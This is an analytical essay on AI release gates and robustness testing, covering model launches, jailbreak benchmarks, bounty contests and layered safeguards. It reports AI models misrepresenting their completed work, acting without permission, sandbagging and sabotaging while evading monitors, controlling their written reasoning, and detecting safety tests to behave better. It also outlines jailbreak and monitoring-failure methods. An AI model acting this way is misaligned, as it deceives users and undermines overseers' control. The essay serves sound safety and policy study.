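Mistral earns 10% to 15% of its revenue from defence and has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces, but it has no published rule that requires it to test a system by attacking it before a customer uses it. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", according to the Future of Life Institute. He argued that a defence ministry has more legitimacy to make those choices than a supplier does. That is a reasonable view of who should decide how an army uses AI, but if the ministry doesn't run such tests, perhaps nobody will.

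Smaller customers are less able than a ministry to fill the gap. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 70% of the largest employers had increased their focus on threat intelligence in response to geopolitical tension, compared with 30% of those with 1,000 staff or fewer. The Forum suggests that small organisations may more often accept a risk than act on it. Those answers concern hostile states rather than AI, but in a small organisation the same few people would have to deal with both.

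A small company can ask its supplier for test results for the exact model version, the attack budget used, and notice of any change, then spend its own testing budget on the parts it added. For Quillmere, those parts are the inbox, the permission to send email, and the question the assistant asks before writing to a new address.

### Cost and skills

Even this narrower test costs money. Quillmere's red team made about 1,944 attempts in its first round. Bhardwaj estimates that testing agents costs $5 to $15 a run. At that price, one round would cost roughly $10,000 to $29,000, excluding salaries. Monthly updates would cost about $117,000 to $350,000 a year to test, and a failed candidate would need a second round. Quillmere's prompts might be much cheaper than Bhardwaj's runs, but the expense would still matter to a start-up.

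Skills are harder to measure. The World Economic Forum found that 54% of organisations cited insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for cyber defence. This is at best indirect evidence of a shortage of people who can attack AI systems, because the question was about using AI as a defensive tool. It is still relevant because both jobs need people who understand security as well as AI, and companies often have to find them in the same small team.

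Cost is a weaker explanation for large developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards that consists only of defences developers already run in production. If one developer can afford to run a defence in production, its competitors usually can too.

Under SaferAI's scoring, a company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and pass marks, would score only 39%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that governance may be weak mainly because companies haven't adopted existing practices, while risk analysis may still need methods that nobody has invented.

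This fits the gates fairly well. Setting a good pass mark for jailbreaks is difficult, and a company can truthfully say it doesn't yet know what the number should be. But once a company has paid for the attacks, a rule that failure stops the release adds almost nothing to the testing bill. The company does give up the freedom to launch after a failure, and in California it also risks a fine for breaking its own rule.

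## What have gates decided in real releases?

Developers rarely cancel a launch because of a safety test, or at least rarely announce doing so. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra rare for a major developer.

The table lists seven decisions from 2022 to 2026. None was a developer's decision to cancel a release because attackers had beaten the model's safeguards.

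| Release | Tests and findings | Who decided | Outcome | Was robustness the deciding ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | More deception and more unauthorised action than its predecessor | OpenAI | No-go | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical cyber ability, with better resistance to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's leadership, after a recommendation from its advisory group | Go with conditions | Partly |
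| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Great skill at finding and exploiting security flaws | Anthropic | Selected organisations only | No, capability was |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Stayed below High even after hostile fine-tuning | OpenAI, after its advisory group's review | Go, after a delay | An attack test was central, but the model passed for lack of ability |
| o3 (April 2025) | Some testers reportedly had less than a week | OpenAI | Go | No |
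| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Staff rushed the tests and found the risk acceptable | OpenAI | Go | No |
| Bing test in India (late 2022) | No prior review by the joint safety board | Microsoft | The test went ahead | No |

### GPT-6.1 Astra: no-go

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

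The reported grounds were deception and acting beyond the authorised task, not failure under attack. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had got worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would go ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Both problems can occur without an attacker. Quillmere's assistant could resist every hidden instruction in a stranger's email and still tell a customer that it had sent a reply when it hadn't. A gate that tested only for jailbreaks and prompt injections might therefore have let GPT-6.1 Astra through.

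*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described this as a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. "Cancellation" seems more accurate, because OpenAI told Zeff it would work on the safety of future models instead, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The standard the model missed is less clear. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar", which leaves the bar undefined. Her comparison with the previous model suggests something like a rule against getting worse. GPT-6 Astra was a demanding baseline, since GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often in one of OpenAI's tests. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been less honest than GPT-6 Astra but more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. If so, OpenAI had raised its standard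 within a few months, which would be to its credit, but outsiders can't confirm this without the scores.

The decision to cancel suggests that safety staff at OpenAI can influence a launch, since researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. But an advisory review can also lead to a cancellation, so the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI used a blocking gate.

This no-go was also easier than most because OpenAI already had new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). The timing was also politically convenient. According to Beaumont, AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI had just paused its most advanced training after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions. None of this means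 the safety grounds were false. The gate would face a harder test if OpenAI had no new product to sell and a rival was about to launch one.

### GPT-6 Astra: go with conditions

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company should halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical.

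OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra could attack real browsers, phones and cloud databases, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI still concluded that the model was Critical.

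OpenAI only partly halted development. On 7 August, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level, it paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

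This may satisfy the rule, which requires safeguards to be specified but not finished. OpenAI restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place. A strict reader could object that some work on Astra continued in August, when nobody knew whether the model was Critical. OpenAI's governance framework allows it to treat such a model as having crossed a threshold, but doesn't require it to.

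**What did OpenAI specify?** It set requirements for two routes to severe harm:

- **Malicious users.** The safeguards must "robustly prevent" people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish.
- **The model itself.** Astra must meet a very high standard of alignment, and the safeguards must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that nobody authorised.

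These are goals, and *Path to Astra* sets no pass mark for them. To meet them, OpenAI combined refusal training with filters, account bans and a stricter setting for users it considers high-risk. It also added monitoring that reads the model's reasoning and can stop its work. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced for its own use of such models needs about 20% more computing power, a substantial increase for a safeguard.

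The main evidence of robustness came from five kinds of test:

| Test | What the testers attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of cyber jailbreaks | The model alone | Refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Known cyber jailbreaks and variations on them | The model with safeguards | No qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks |
| Automated search for new jailbreaks | The model with safeguards | Some attacks obtained help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences |
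| Jailbreaking by four outside companies | The model with safeguards | No jailbreak that met the criteria for severity |
| SecureBio's biology requests | The model with safeguards | Refused 82.9% of harmful requests, up from 66.2%, but allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99% |

The automated search is the most informative of these. Its attackers could see Astra's private reasoning and the rules behind its safeguards, which outsiders can't. In one part of the search, running Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the attacking models. With that much compute, the attackers got past the safeguards. OpenAI added defences against the jailbreaks it had found, and was still testing those defences against new attacks when it published the results. Quillmere's red team would have had to start again before launch.

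The outside companies' finding of "none" refers only to serious, usable jailbreaks, so some lesser attacks may have succeeded. A jailbreak counted only if it got past OpenAI's policies and left the model able to do useful work. That rule is sensible because some jailbreaks confuse a model so badly that its answers are worthless.

No published criterion explains why 91.5% was enough. GPT-6 Sol, which came out later in September, refused 79.8% of the same cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI rated that model High rather than Critical, so its safeguards didn't have to be as strong. An outsider can't tell whether a score of 80% would have blocked Astra's release, or whether stronger filters would have compensated.

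Astra did worse than the previous model on one adversarial result. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage tasks. It was also much better at controlling its written reasoning, following instructions about how to think 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in reasoning of similar length. This weakens a safeguard that relies on reading the reasoning.

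OpenAI disclosed the decline but released the model. It argued that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions, and that the worrying results mostly came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for getting worse in other ways. The two decisions can be consistent, since monitoring is a second line of defence and honesty is part of the first. They show that OpenAI doesn't treat every regression as a reason to block a release.

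After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership determined that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days (Axios, *Welcome to the AGI era*, 2026). The head start gave businesses some time to fix weaknesses in their own systems (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

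A longer-lasting condition restricts the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and later to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% for Astra with Daybreak Blue. An attacker who can't jailbreak the ordinary version might therefore try to steal a defender's account. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires extra account security for individual members of the programme.

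This case comes closest of the seven to a robustness gate. OpenAI delayed parts of the release while it strengthened and tested the protections, and under its framework it could not release a Critical model without them. But robustness was only one of several grounds, along with alignment, monitoring and restricted access.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction based on capability

Several months earlier, Anthropic had restricted its own strong cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, including Apple, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic limited access because the model could exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them. Semafor compared OpenAI's phased release of Astra to this restricted release.

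Anthropic restricted this release because it was worried about what the model could do, not because the model had failed a robustness test. According to the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so the company could have released the model more widely without breaking its policy. The decision is therefore closer to the result of an advisory review than to that of a blocking gate.

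The restriction may have protected the public better than a good jailbreak score would have, because a criminal needs access to a model to jailbreak it. But that protection depended on Anthropic continuing to choose caution, and a written rule would have made that choice harder to reverse.

### gpt-oss: go

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Anyone who downloaded them could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, so OpenAI would have learned little about the worst case from testing how well the refusals withstood jailbreaks.

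OpenAI's researchers therefore imitated what a well-funded attacker might do, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises in which it could write and run code.

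The altered model stayed below the High threshold in both areas and did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had also rated below High. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models and did not substantially advance what was already available. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and OpenAI released both models.

There had been a hold first. In July, Sam Altman postponed the launch to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas.

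The attack budget was unusually realistic because the researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match at the time. The model passed because even an attacker who defeated every safeguard wouldn't have gained enough ability to cause severe harm. The pass isn't evidence that the model's refusals were robust, since the researchers removed them.

That conclusion can become outdated, because an attacker in 2026 has better training methods and better tools to connect to the same weights. The comparison with other open models can also miss a large total increase in capability if each developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last one.

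The test also covered only severe harm. OpenAI reported that both models were generally worse than its o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. This weakness matters to anyone building a product such as Quillmere's, but it didn't stop the release, and OpenAI left those developers to add their own protections.

### Bypassed and shortened reviews

A gate can also fail because nobody uses it or because testers have too little time. Most evidence for these cases comes from employees and journalists, so the companies' replies matter.

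**The GPT-4 test in India.** OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

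A release gate can be bypassed without anyone overruling it. A pipeline that blocked unapproved models would have stopped the test, but a committee could act only if somebody told it about the test. OpenAI's directors apparently had the same problem. In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that one of them had learned of the test from an employee. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, another director, asked for the records, they showed approval for only one.

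In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the testing took nine days, with some staff working 20 hours a day. It also reported that a later analysis found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards.

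OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team told the *Post* that the tests had met the company's requirements but that this was not the best way to do them. In the system card it published that August, OpenAI rated persuasion as a medium risk, which its policy at the time allowed.

Outside red teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for months, but that doesn't settle whether the testing was rushed. They may have found a great deal in early versions while the staff who assessed catastrophic risks still had to hurry. The fixed launch date is more troubling than the number of days, because a team can test well in nine days if its tools are ready and a bad result can delay the launch. If the launch invitations have already gone out, the testers know they are expected to pass the model.

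In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months for earlier ones. Testers had had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. The newspaper also reported complaints that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released, and had done little of the fine-tuning needed to measure the worst case.

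OpenAI answered that automated tests had sped up its work and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It said the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones, and that there was no agreed recipe for the fine-tuning tests.

The reply about automation is partly convincing. Software can try a million known jailbreaks overnight, which no human team could do in six months. It helps less with abilities that testers find only after weeks of learning how to work with a model. Four months later, OpenAI's work on gpt-oss addressed much of the complaint about fine-tuning, at least for that release. A developer should be able to check the claim that two versions are "basically identical" by rerunning a sample of the tests on the final version.

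### Why the public cases are a biased sample

Outsiders mostly see the models that pass. Developers usually have no reason to publish a system card for a model they drop. California's law and the European Code of Practice also tie their required reports to release, so a developer may never have to produce one for a cancelled model.

Developers probably repair most blocked candidates rather than cancel them, and the public sees only the version that ships. Suppose a developer takes 20 candidates to the gate and 8 fail. The developer repairs and releases 6, quietly abandons one, and announces that it has cancelled the other. The gate stopped 40% of the candidates, most of them temporarily, but the public sees 18 releases and one cancellation, which suggests that it stopped about 5%.

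The opposite error is just as possible. If those 8 candidates had failed and executives had released them all unchanged, the public would have seen 20 launches and perhaps 20 reassuring system cards. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is unusual because the company published both its limit for dishonesty and a score that exceeded it. When a developer publishes no limit, outsiders can't tell whether a release met the standard.

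News coverage also skews which cases are known. Reporters learned of the Bing test and the rushed GPT-4o tests from people who were unhappy about them, while staff who saw a gate work properly had little reason to call a journalist. Companies are more willing to announce caution when it makes them look responsible. OpenAI accounts for most of the cases here, partly because it releases many models and attracts a lot of attention. A less prominent developer could have skipped far more tests without anyone reporting it.

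A count of past no-go decisions therefore can't show how often AI models fail or how often gates succeed. Calculating those rates would require developers to report the first test result for every candidate that reached a gate, including those they repaired or dropped.

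## Do released models hold up against attack as the gate predicted?

A developer that passes a model at a robustness gate is in effect predicting that attacks will fail about as often after release as they did in testing. Outside testers can check this by attacking the released model. They usually get past the safeguards with enough effort, but the effort required varies greatly between models, and few of their results correspond to a figure in a system card.

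### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, publishes a record of its safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026, the tracker's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse each covered 54 models. The attacks are single-message or multi-turn jailbreaks that ask for help with weapons. Gray Swan reports the "chance of a break within one attempt" and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

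| Model | Developer | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are rates per attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one chemical break in ten attempts would be 44% for Gemini 4 Neon and 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The nearest system card figure is for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that it refused 98.2% of jailbreaks in OpenAI's most severe biology category, so 1.8% succeeded. Comparing that with Gray Swan's 2.9% can't establish that the newer model is weaker, because the figures come from different models and different attacks. OpenAI also tested Astra without its production safeguards, while Gray Swan's benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold. The newer model may still be weaker, since OpenAI found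 the 6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects.

### When a card and an outside test seem to disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol is a better case, because OpenAI and an outside group, FAR.AI, both published results for it. The model refused only 10.3% of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks, but in July 2026 FAR.AI ranked it among the two best-protected of the four models it had tested.

FAR.AI's method, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, was to break known jailbreaks into building blocks and recombine them automatically into several hundred thousand prompts. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one:

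| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |

Both results for GPT-5.6 Sol can be right. OpenAI attacked the bare model with prompts written to defeat earlier GPT models, whereas FAR.AI set out to test the full set of safeguards, including filters and monitors. This suggests that much of the protection came from safeguards outside the model. A gate based only on tests of the bare model would have made the product seem far more vulnerable than it was.

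Grok gives the opposite impression. xAI had reported violations on only 1 to 2% of requests when users tried to jailbreak Grok 4.20. The results don't contradict each other, because Grok 4.5 is a different version, and they might not even if the version were the same. Suppose testers try 100 jailbreak templates, and one works on 80% of harmful requests while the other 99 never work. The average success rate is only 0.8%, but an attacker who finds the working template can reuse it and succeed 80% of the time.

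Testers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful goals and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. A tester with one lenient judge would count more jailbreaks in the same replies. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report by the research group GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

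Agreement between a card and an outside test can be weak evidence of robustness if both tests were easy. In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) sent 84 cases to each of ten models and found little harmful compliance. But each model had one chance to answer each prompt, with no tools or earlier conversation, and Eslamimehr warns that the results do not establish an upper limit on the help an attacker could get.

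### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for most of the leading developers, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. By May 2026, its red team had gotten hacking tips from OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT chatbot in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star.

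Six hours is a respectable result by earlier standards. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Xander Davies, who leads the red team, compares two models released six months apart. The first was broken in about 10 minutes, and the second took more than seven hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort for certain kinds of malicious request.

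The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, compares two models to describe an improvement in resistance to attack "between model generations", although that phrase suggests a general trend. The experts broke the first model with a public attack they already knew. Other models released at about the same time took between 30 minutes and five hours to break, depending on the developer, and the institute had broken every model it tried.

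The experts who spent these hours had help that an ordinary attacker would not have. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute access to unreleased prototypes, to versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and to the private reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the experts could attack the others separately. Someone without that help would probably take longer to find a first jailbreak, but could copy a published one almost immediately.

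### Prize contests and bounties

Public contests use a crowd instead of a few experts to attack models. Gray Swan's latest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and offered 24 models as anonymous targets. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

Gray Swan also publishes contest totals for 26 tested models. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, counting each message as one, and 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 successes each. A developer worried about skilled attackers would learn more from that quarter's success rate than from the overall rate.

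A bounty operator's catalogue can also reveal how many old attacks still work on a new model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already had on file. Eleven worked within hours, according to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* (June 2026), and the testing stopped only because Anthropic suspended access to the model. 0DIN sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to make the number sound alarming.

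The eleven jailbreaks that worked in June do not necessarily contradict FAR.AI's July report of no universal jailbreak. Some or all of the eleven may have been narrow, working on a few requests rather than three quarters of a domain. Anthropic may also have changed the safeguards before it brought the model back.

Judging whether a released model held up as predicted requires knowing how severe its jailbreaks are as well as how many there are. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it published a draft scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing new, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. That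 would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it.

A developer could use such a scale to set a pass mark, for instance by refusing to release a model with any unfixed jailbreak rated 3 or above. Anthropic has proposed the scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss jailbreaks, and is still asking for criticism of it.

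### Why the results diverge

Some attacks are invented after the red team finishes its work. A developer that finished testing in January 2026 could not have included Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced that February. This automated technique generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

New attacks explain fewer of the failures than one might expect. Some of the attacks were already known or used public material, and a gate should catch those. 0DIN's eleven attacks were already in its catalogue. Some of the jailbreaks that worked for FAR.AI used pieces from public forums and code repositories, which FAR.AI thought a person could find in about fifteen minutes of searching.

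The product also changes after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology refusal test shift from day to day, and cites this as evidence that developers keep adjusting their safeguards. Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began using it to power Dots, its always-on agents, putting the model in a very different setting.

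Small settings can matter a lot. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents did office work in realistic applications full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as leaking data or making unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases. When the testers added a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 8.0%. The test involved no attacker, but Quillmere's repair also relied on asking the user for confirmation. A customer who switched that off would have a different product from the one the red team tested.

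Settings can differ between users on the same day. OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers high-risk, so an outside tester who sends thousands of attacks from one account might test a more cautious model than a new user would get.

Developers also train against the attacks they know about and concentrate on the harms they most want to prevent. That is sensible, but it makes the tested areas look better than the rest. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes to get help with other harmful requests. Davies attributes the gap to the companies' targeted investment, and says this is why a model can look robust in its system card and then produce toxic posts for people on Twitter the same week.

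A model may score well partly because it is familiar with the test. OpenAI's results put an upper limit on this effect for GPT-6 Astra, because half of the fixed jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Even if every failure in the severe biology set fell in that half, Astra still refused 96.4% of the unfamiliar prompts. For cyber jailbreaks, the overall score was 91.5% and the same worst case is 83%. So Astra had learned something more general than a list of old attacks, although an unfamiliar attacker built by the same company is still an easier test than the public.

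The last reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with new models and read the models' reasoning. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspecting it was being evaluated in 8.83% of the replays, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original coding work. In December 2026 OpenAI said that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, which summarises a report by The Decoder.

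The good results may still be real. GPT-6 Sol received 36% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in those replays, and the reduction was still about 37% when OpenAI left out every task on which any of the models had expressed a suspicion. But leaving out those tasks doesn't remove cases where a model was suspicious and didn't write it down. The replays also tested misbehaviour, not jailbreaks. I expect the effect on a jailbreak test to depend on how the request is disguised. A model may refuse a prompt that looks like a red-team exercise but answer the same request when it is hidden in plausible work.

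### Can one decision secure a model whose attackers keep learning?

Critics of release gates can make a strong case from this evidence. The public has years to attack a model that the red team tested for a few weeks. The British institute has broken every model it tested, and Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. A pass reflects what attackers could do in the month of the test, and it may reassure managers and customers long after it is out of date.

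Defenders of gates can accept nearly all of that. In their view, a gate sets a minimum standard that keeps out models that are easy to break on the day of release. The developer then relies on staged release, monitoring, repair and withdrawal to deal with problems that appear later.

There is fairly good evidence that a gate can enforce a minimum standard of robustness. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, against which some developer already runs defences. A gate that tested models against a decent set of known attacks, and blocked release if they failed, could have stopped a model that can be broken for $58. FAR.AI also says that passing its minimum standard does not certify a model as secure.

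Robustness also seems to come from deliberate work on defences. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Developers therefore can't count on the next model being safer because it is more capable. They have to work on its defences, and making the launch depend on those defences gives them a good reason to do so.

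There is less evidence on the later measures. Fable 5 shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model and bring it back. Anthropic now considers outside reports submitted through a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws. When OpenAI tried historical jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, it found no material regressions, so old fixes had mostly lasted. The British team also reports its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

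Monitoring works best against attackers who need a lot of help. OpenAI argues that someone building a biological weapon would need tailored advice over many steps, so a single jailbroken answer matters less if the company can ban the account before the next one. The argument is much weaker for Quillmere, where one successful email can leak a bank statement. OpenAI's monitor for agents looks for unauthorised data transfers, but it runs alongside the agent and may react too late. For some requests sent through OpenAI's API, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

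Nor do several layers multiply protection as neatly as one might hope. Suppose refusals, a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. Eslamimehr adds the possibility of a common cause, such as a disguise that none of the layers has seen, which defeats them all together with probability *γ*. The chance that an attack gets through is then at most

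*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *ε*₁ × *ε*₂ × *ε*₃

where each *ε* is the rate at which one layer misses attacks otherwise. With *γ* at 2%, the limit is about 2.1%, some twenty times worse than under independence, and adding a fourth layer would barely change it. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its filters for this reason, to make them less likely to fail together.

Eslamimehr proposes making the later measures part of the gate. A signed release record would list the test results, unresolved problems, monitoring, the plan for rolling back to an earlier version, and an expiry date for the approval. In principle, this would address the complaint about stale passes. Eslamimehr supports the proposal with mathematical proofs under stated assumptions, but not with a trial at a company that releases models.

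Most of the reply fails for published weights because a developer can neither monitor nor recall them, and Davies reports much less progress in protecting such models. Nearly all the protection then depends on the single decision before release, so that decision should be stricter.

### Measuring the effect of a gate

None of these tests isolates the effect of a gate. OpenAI and xAI both had written blocking rules when FAR.AI published its results, yet the cost of breaking their models differed more than a hundredfold. A written rule is evidently not enough, but four models are too few to conclude much else. Companies with strict gates may also spend more on safeguards, and that spending, rather than the gate, could explain a good result. Researchers would struggle even to identify which companies have gates because, as Eslamimehr points out, publishing a framework is not evidence that a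 company has implemented it.

A useful study would follow one developer before and after it adopted a blocking gate. Outsiders would attack every release candidate, including those that failed the gate, with the same budget. The difference in robustness between a failed candidate and the version that shipped would be the closest available measure of the gate's effect, although the engineers might have made some of the same fixes without the gate.
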